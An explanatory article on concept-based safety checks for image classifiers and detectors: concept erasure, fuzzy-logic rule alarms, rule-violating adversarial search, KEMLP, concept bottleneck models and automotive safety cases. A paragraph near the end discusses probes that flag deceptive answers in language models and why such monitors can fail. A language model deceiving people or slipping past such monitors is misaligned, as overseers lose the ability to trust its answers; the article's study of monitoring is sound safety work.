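| One block of earlier layers | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method was right about most of the mistakes in the first two rows. In the third row, the damage was in an earlier block, but the method attributed most of it to the last layer. The split between 61 and 84 is therefore hard to trust, because the original network's faults may be as localised as that damage.

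The researchers also used comparisons between concepts to look for the causes of mistakes. Their 18 concepts gave a grid of 324 comparisons, and they recorded how often each one held for a group of pictures. For trucks that ResNet18 classified correctly, "wheels" and "metallic" usually scored higher than concepts unrelated to trucks, but "text" often did not. When they attributed a truck's misclassification to the earlier layers, comparisons involving wheels or text were among those that changed most.

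The same grid can serve as an alarm while the system runs. For each new picture, Hu and colleagues check whether its comparisons look more like those of correctly classified pictures or those of mistakes. They report about 80 per cent accuracy in detecting both ordinary mistakes and deliberately altered pictures. But their overall detection rate for ordinary mistakes is only 16.3 per cent, while 95.1 per cent of correct answers raised no alarm. The 16.3 per cent can't be an average of the detection rates for the separate classes, which run from 50 to 100 per cent. Each rate also depends on very few cases, because the test used only a quarter of the 163 mistakes, or about 41 pictures.

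All of this requires CLIP to identify reliably what a picture shows. CLIP was 98.8 per cent accurate on the original photographs, but its accuracy fell to 14.8 per cent when the researchers changed the brightness, which also varies in everyday driving.

### Erasing concepts

The comparisons between "wheels" and "ears" measure what can be decoded from ResNet18, but they don't show that it uses either concept. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues test whether the network uses a concept by changing its activations. They translate the activations into CLIP's space, erase some concepts, translate the result back and run the rest of the network on it.

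The method searches for two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the network's answer when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the answer. For a picture of a truck, keeping only "wheels" might preserve the answer, while changing it might require erasing both "wheels" and "metallic".

One of their erasure methods makes the smallest change to the activations that sets the unwanted concepts to zero and leaves the others as they were. If the concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1, erasing a concept c from z gives

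z − (c·z)c.

For example, if c = (1, 0), then (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). Real concept directions overlap, so the general formula also has to correct for the effect on the other concepts.

Canizales and colleagues applied this to CLIP itself and to versions of ResNet18 and VGG-19, using everyday photographs and satellite images. They started with 150 to 300 concepts and found as many as thousands of explanations per picture. In most of the groups they studied, such as correctly classified cars, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover all the pictures, excluding those whose classification didn't change even when all the concepts were erased. Some common explanations made little sense, such as "fairy" and "coal" for satellite images of farmland that CLIP classified correctly.

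Proving that "wheels" alone is enough would require testing every combination of the other concepts, since restoring one of them might change the network's answer. With 300 concepts, there are 2²⁹⁹ combinations. Canizales and colleagues assume that if the network gives its original answer, restoring a concept never changes it. They then need to test only the case where everything except "wheels" is erased.

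This assumption is often false. When Canizales and colleagues restored up to ten random concepts to sets that had passed the test, the answer stayed the same in 52.5 to 99.1 per cent of cases, depending on the network and the group of pictures. Many of the abductive explanations are therefore not guaranteed to be sufficient. The contrastive explanations don't have this problem, because the researchers prove that the smallest contrastive sets are correct without the assumption.

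Both kinds of explanation also depend on whether the erasure works. The researchers checked this with probes trained on labelled pictures. A probe should give about 1 if its concept is present and 0 if it is absent. On pictures with wheels but no ears, the "wheels" probe gave 0.92 at first. After they erased "wheels" in CLIP's space and translated the activations back, it still gave 0.79. Erasing "ears" instead lowered it to 0.84, which means much of the drop had little to do with wheels. The method worked better for "wings" in ResNet18, where erasure lowered the score from 0.18 to −0.27. If the network still classifies a picture as a truck after "wheels" is erased, it may not need the concept to recognise a truck, or its activations may still encode wheels.

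## Rules over concepts as a check while the system runs

Researchers erase concepts and prove rules before a network goes into use, but probes can check the network while it runs. They compare its answer for each new picture with the concepts in its intermediate layers and raise an alarm if the two conflict. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, built such a check for networks that find people in photographs.

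The rules for such a check come from everyday knowledge. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) gives the example "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". A typical detector has no output for eyes, so engineers can't check this rule against its outputs directly. A probe adds that output without changing the network.

### Body parts without a person

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and gives each box a class and a score. Schwalbe and colleagues used two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, both already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They trained linear probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles, each on one intermediate layer. Like the earlier probes for digits, each probe outputs a map of values between 0 and 1. COCO includes the positions of people's eyes and joints,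 so they made labels for the probes by drawing discs at these points and lines along the limbs.

At each pixel, the check applies the rule "if this is part of a body, it is part of a person". The value for "body part" combines the five maps. The value for "person" is the score of the detector's box around the pixel, or 0 if there is no box. Fuzzy logic then turns the two values into a degree of truth between 0 and 1, where ordinary logic allows only true and false. In the version that uses multiplication, "not a" is 1 − a and "a and b" is ab. The researchers read "a implies b" as "not a, or b", which gives

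1 − a + ab.

The alarm value is 1 minus this degree of truth, or a(1 − b). A pixel with scores of 0.8 for "body part" and 0.1 for "person" has an alarm value of 0.72. If the "person" score were 0.9, the alarm value would be 0.08.

Another common definition of "implies" sets the degree of truth to b/a whenever b is smaller than a. Suppose an empty patch of road scores 0.02 for "body part" and 0.005 for "person". The degree of truth would be 0.25 and the alarm value 0.75, although there is hardly any sign of a body. The researchers tried this definition and got many false alarms.

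### How many mistakes the alarm found

To keep a single odd pixel from setting off the alarm, Schwalbe and colleagues averaged the alarm values over every square of 33 by 33 pixels, about the height of a typical head. The highest average became the alarm value for the whole picture. They counted a picture as faulty if people that the detector had missed covered at least half of such a square. The table gives the results for the multiplication version, after an adjustment that makes the probes' confidences more accurate:

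| | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| How often a faulty picture has a higher alarm value than a correct one (guessing: 50%) | 63.2% | 69.6% |
| F1 with an alarm threshold of 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.523 |
| F1 with the best threshold | 0.465 | 0.753 |

With a low threshold, the alarm found at least 98 per cent of EfficientDet's faulty pictures, and at least 60 per cent of the alarms were correct. With a high threshold, at least 95 per cent of the alarms were correct, but it found only about a tenth of the faulty pictures.

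These figures mean little unless we know how often the detector fails. The paper gives the share of faulty pictures as 27.7 per cent. At that share, an alarm that went off for every picture would have an F1 of 0.434, and the best score for Mask R-CNN is only slightly better. The same share can't apply to EfficientDet, because an alarm that found 98 per cent of the faults with 60 per cent precision would then rank a faulty picture above a correct one at least 73 per cent of the time. The other scores are consistent with a share of up to about 60 per cent. If it was that high, an alarm that went off for every picture would have done about as well.

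The researchers conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial proportion of detection errors. It does, but it also raises many false alarms. The alarm was better at locating mistakes within a picture. A pixel from a missed person had a higher alarm value than another pixel about 83 to 85 per cent of the time, though many of those other pixels were probably background and easy to dismiss.

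Weak probes may explain some of the false alarms. In Mask R-CNN, the IoU of the probes' maps ranged from 0.44 for eyes to 0.18 for wrists, and in EfficientDet it was lower for every body part. Fuzzy logic helped most when nobody had tuned the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, EfficientDet's F1 was 0.421 with ordinary logic and 0.500 with fuzzy logic. With the best thresholds, the scores were 0.749 and 0.751.

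The rule may be more useful to engineers before the system runs. The researchers found recurring mistakes in the pictures with the lowest degree of truth. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around partly hidden people, and seemed to confuse people with animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Engineers could collect more training pictures of these cases.

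Schwalbe and colleagues also tried the reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, to find boxes with no person in them. Only 1.6 per cent of Mask R-CNN's boxes were wrong in this way. An alarm based on the rule ranked a wrong box above a correct one about 93 per cent of the time, but its best F1 was only 0.25. A low F1 is almost unavoidable when mistakes are this rare. Suppose an alarm goes off for 90 per cent of wrong boxes and 10 per cent of correct ones. Among 1,000 boxes, it would catch about 14 of the 16 wrong ones and raise 98 false alarms.

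A rule can also be wrong. The researchers warn that assumptions about typical anatomy may lead to unfair safety guarantees, because the check may work less well for people whose anatomy is different.

### The stop-sign rule in numbers

The same method works for the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign". Suppose the probes give 0.9 for red and 0.8 for octagonal, while the classifier gives only 0.3 for "stop sign". A second version of fuzzy logic uses the smaller of two values for "and" and the larger for "or". The two versions compare as follows:

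| Step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Red and octagonal | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Truth of the rule | 1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.496 | the larger of 1 − 0.8 and 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Alarm value | 0.504 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm goes off in both versions, but only just in the product version. If the octagon probe gave 0.6 instead of 0.8, the alarm value would be 0.378 in the product version and 0.6 in the minimum version, so only the minimum version would raise an alarm.

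If r, o and s are the three confidences, the alarm value is r·o·(1 − s) in the product version, and the smallest of r, o and 1 − s in the minimum version. The product shrinks with every concept we add to the rule. Adding the lettering with confidence 0.8 to the original example lowers the product from 0.504 to 0.403 but leaves the minimum at 0.7. A threshold that suits a short rule may therefore be too high for a longer one.

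Both versions depend on the probes' confidences being well calibrated, so that a probe that gives 0.8 is right about 80 per cent of the time. Schwalbe and colleagues found that calibration depended heavily on the loss function used to train the probes. Losses that give extra weight to rare concepts, which earlier researchers had recommended, produced badly distorted confidences.

### Searching for pictures that break a rule

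An alarm reveals violations only on pictures the system encounters, so Dankworth and Schwalbe propose searching for violations in advance. Their attack looks for the smallest change to a picture that makes a rule false, whereas an ordinary attack looks for the smallest change that alters the picture's label. It attaches probes to the network, computes the rule's degree of truth and uses existing attack methods to push this value towards zero. These methods work because truth in fuzzy logic, unlike in ordinary logic, varies gradually, so a program can calculate how each pixel affects the truth of the rule.

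Suppose a stop sign starts with a confidence of 0.95 each for red, octagonal and "stop sign". The product version gives an alarm value of 0.045. A change that lowers only the "stop sign" score to 0.2 raises the alarm value to 0.722. If the change also lowers red to 0.2, the alarm value is 0.152. The search therefore favours changes that remove the label but leave its concepts in place.

The next table shows how different changes to a picture of a stop sign affect the label and two rules:

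| What the network and probes report after the change | Label changes | Breaks "red and octagonal implies stop sign" | Breaks "not octagonal implies not a stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, octagonal, not a stop sign | yes | yes | no |
| Not red, octagonal, not a stop sign | yes | no | no |
| Red, not octagonal, stop sign | no | no | yes |

An ordinary attack would never report the change in the last row, because the label stays the same.

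Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the set of outputs that break a rule is no larger than the set an ordinary attack aims for. Outputs break the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" when they include red and octagonal but not "stop sign". The ordinary attack aims for any outputs without "stop sign", so its target includes all those that break the rule. Of the eight combinations of three yes-or-no outputs, four lack "stop sign", and only one of those breaks the rule.

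The proof doesn't show how hard it is to find a picture that produces these outputs, and the search can take longer when fewer outputs qualify. Having fewer outputs may help a program that works backwards through the layers and tracks every set of activations that could lead to a violation. Each probe divides its layer's activations with a flat boundary, so the program could discard those on the wrong side. The paper sketches this procedure but doesn't measure whether it is faster.

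The other benefits are hypotheses too. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect that pictures that break rules will be especially useful for retraining, because the rules contain human knowledge about the task. In their 2025 paper, they plan experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and ImageNet but report none. They also note that retraining may change the layers so much that the probes stop working, and suggest freezing the layers up to the probes or retraining the probes along with the network.

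It is also unclear what a violation would mean. In the last row of the table, the network may no longer represent the octagon, or the change may only have made the probe give a wrong reading. Dankworth and Schwalbe think attacking the concepts is probably easier than attacking the logic that connects them, because the probes are imperfect.

### Separate detectors joined by rules

An octagon detector can be a separate model that doesn't use the classifier's activations. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes KEMLP, a system that combines a sign classifier with separate models that recognise colours, shapes and contents such as lettering. KEMLP also corrects the classifier's answer, whereas the alarm only warns that it may be wrong.

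KEMLP uses rules that state sufficient conditions and rules that state necessary ones, such as "a stop sign is an octagon". It scores each possible answer by adding the classifier's weight if the classifier predicts that answer, plus the weight of every rule the answer doesn't break. The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score.

Suppose the classifier has a weight of 2 and the octagon rule a weight of 3. The classifier reports a stop sign, but the shape model finds no octagon. "Stop sign" earns 2 points for agreeing with the classifier, and "not a stop sign" earns 3 for respecting the rule. The probability of a stop sign is

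e² / (e² + e³) = 0.27,

so KEMLP overrules the classifier. If the shape model does find an octagon, neither answer breaks the rule. The totals are 5 and 3, and the probability is 0.88, exactly what the classifier's weight alone would give. A necessary condition can thus count against a stop sign but never in favour of one.

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 12 types of German sign. For the attack on physical signs, they replaced the German stop signs with American ones. The table shows accuracy for an ordinary classifier and for one trained to resist small changes to the pixels:

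| Test pictures | Ordinary classifier | With KEMLP | Classifier trained against attacks | With KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered signs | 99.4% | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| Physically altered stop signs | 5% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 90% |
| Pixels changed by up to 8 steps out of 255 | 43.1% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| Pixels changed by up to 32 steps | 3.6% | 26.1% | 13.0% | 30.6% |
| Artificial fog | 76.2% | 78.1% | 59.1% | 67.4% |

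The rise from 5 to 87.5 per cent is large, but it may come from a test of only 40 pictures, since every accuracy reported for the physical attack is a multiple of 2.5 per cent. These attacks also targeted only the classifier. Gürel and colleagues tested attackers who trained an imitation of the whole system and attacked that, and KEMLP still did better than the classifier alone. An attacker with full access to the shape and colour models could attack them directly.

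Their theory explains why separate models can help. In a simplified case, the classifier is always right on normal pictures and always wrong on attacked ones. Each kind of rule has n models, which give the right signal with probability α and a wrong one with probability ε. The accuracy of the whole system is then at least

1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²).

With α = 0.8, ε = 0.2 and n = 5, this is 97.3 per cent, although each model is mediocre on its own. But the proof assumes that the models' errors are independent for a given class and kind of picture. If fog hides both the shape and the lettering, ten models may be no more accurate than one.

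### Networks trained with concept labels

Engineers can also build the concepts into the classifier. In a concept bottleneck model, the first part of the network predicts a fixed list of concepts, and the second part predicts the class from those predictions alone. In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) designed one for the German signs, using 43 concepts sorted into groups such as shape and number.

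One example is a system that hands control back to the driver when it recognises a roadworks sign, which is white and triangular with a construction symbol. If the network misses a sign, engineers can see which of these concepts it got wrong. Grouping the concepts also allows simple checks. For instance, a sign has only one shape, so a network that detects both an octagon and a disc has made a mistake, whatever class the sign belongs to.

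Such a model computes the class from the concept outputs, so showing that the network uses them doesn't require intervening on the activations. But those outputs can carry information unrelated to their names, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the list contained only "round" and "red border". The signs for 30 and 50 have both, so these concepts can't distinguish them. If the two parts train together and the first passes on its exact confidences, the network can lower its error by giving "round" a confidence of 0.95 for a 30 and 0.85 for a 50. Both values count as "yes", so "round" is still perfectly accurate, but the second part now uses it to tell the two speed limits apart.

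Costa de Araujo and colleagues train the two parts one after the other and pass only a yes or no for each concept from the first to the second. Both signs in the example then produce the same two answers, so the second part can't tell them apart. A safety engineer would want to discover that the network needs digits on its list of concepts.

A yes-or-no answer can still depend on the wrong feature, as Heidemann and colleagues found with digits. If the output for "octagon" actually detects the word STOP, checking the octagon rule would compare the stop-sign class with another indicator of a stop sign. The two would agree even if the network ignored shape.

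Concept bottleneck models also need concept labels for all their training pictures. Road signs are easy to label because the class determines the concepts, but labelling eyes and wrists in street scenes would be a lot of work. To add a bottleneck to an existing network, engineers have to retrain at least part of it.

### When the probe fails with the network

A probe on an existing network adds only one set of weighted sums to a calculation the network already performs, and it needs comparatively few labelled pictures. It also uses the same information that the later layers receive. If the probe finds an arm but the detector reports no person, engineers know that a later layer had the information and did not use it.

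The drawback is that one fault can affect both the classifier and the probe used to check it. Suppose a classifier misses 10 per cent of stop signs, and the octagon probe also fails on 10 per cent of them. If the failures are independent, the probe still finds the octagon in nine out of ten signs that the classifier missed, and only 1 per cent of all stop signs are missed by both. If both failures come from the same damaged activations, all 10 per cent are missed without an alarm. The probe's overall accuracy is 90 per cent in either case, so to judge the alarm we need to measure how often the probe works when the classifier is wrong.

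When the concept scores and the class score are both wrong, the rule can look satisfied. A faded stop sign might produce 0.3 for red, 0.2 for octagonal and 0.1 for "stop sign". The product version then gives an alarm value of only 0.3 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.054, because a rule about red octagons is nearly true of anything that seems neither red nor octagonal. Similarly, the proof does not cover the missed bends in the motorway study.

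Deliberate attacks are likely to cause such joint failures. The attack that made the scene classifier mistake a ski resort for a bedroom also weakened its units for snow and mountains. Dankworth and Schwalbe cite other work in which attacks changed the concepts inside a network or fooled the tools that detect them.

Schwalbe and colleagues report that the alarm caught a smaller share of Mask R-CNN's mistakes than of EfficientDet's, and they attribute this to gaps in EfficientDet's logic. The difference may also arise because when Mask R-CNN, the stronger network, misses a person, it has usually failed to detect the arms and legs too, so the probes have nothing to find.

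A probe on an earlier layer would share fewer layers with the answer, although complex concepts may be harder to read there. A separate model shares no layers with the classifier, but it receives the same picture, so glare or dirt on the lens can affect both.

Researchers also use probes to monitor language models, for example to flag deceptive answers. As with traffic-sign classifiers, the probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations, but an unusual input can disturb the probe and the model together. Deception is much harder to label than an octagon, which people agree on and can draw without the word STOP. A probe trained on lies that a model was instructed to tell may detect the instruction instead of the lie. A single deception probe also lacks the second source of information that a rule provides by comparing a concept with the network's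 answer.

### What a safety case would need

In the car industry, a check like this would be one part of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Costa de Araujo and colleagues base their safety case on an existing template, which requires evidence about the specification, the data, the design, the tested performance and the detection of failures during operation. A rule-based alarm counts as failure detection and can't make up for gaps in the other areas. Schwalbe divides the failures of such networks into poor generalisation, lack of robustness and faulty internal logic, and concept rules mainly address the last of these.

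The safety case would have to show that the probe detects the concept it is named after. For the octagon, that requires testing the probe on pictures of octagons without red paint or lettering, like the artificial signs described earlier. The test should report missed octagons separately from false detections, because a missed octagon can keep the alarm from going off. The untrained baseline matters less here than for claims about learning, because the alarm works just as well if the architecture, rather than the training, made octagons readable.

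Whether the network must also use the concept depends on what engineers claim in the safety case. If they claim that the classifier recognises stop signs partly by their shape, they have to change the octagon's representation inside the network and show that the answer changes. They don't need this evidence if they claim only that the alarm catches missed stop signs. A concept that the network doesn't use may even make a better alarm, since whatever caused the classifier's error may have left that concept intact. But later layers often lose information that isn't needed for the answer, as seems to have happened in the motorway network with vehicles in the next lane.

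The hardest evidence to collect concerns unfamiliar pictures. The probe has to work on signs that are faded, dirty, half covered or lit by headlights, and especially on those that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose engineers want to be 95 per cent confident that the probe misses the octagon in fewer than 1 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. Even if it never fails in the test, they need 299 such mistakes, because

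0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

A classifier that misses 1 per cent of stop signs would have to process about 30,000 pictures of them to produce about 300 misses, and that is more than half the size of the German benchmark. Engineers could create difficult pictures artificially, but they would have to show that these resemble the ones a car will encounter. They could also add an alarm for unfamiliar activations, as the motorway study did, which doesn't depend on the octagon probe.

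Finally, the safety case has to specify what the car does when the alarm goes off. The system for roadworks returns control to the driver, which is reasonable if it happens rarely. With EfficientDet's low threshold, up to four in ten alarms were false, even though the detector often failed on the photographs used. A detector good enough for a car would make far fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the alarms would be false unless the alarm also improved. Drivers might then learn to ignore them.
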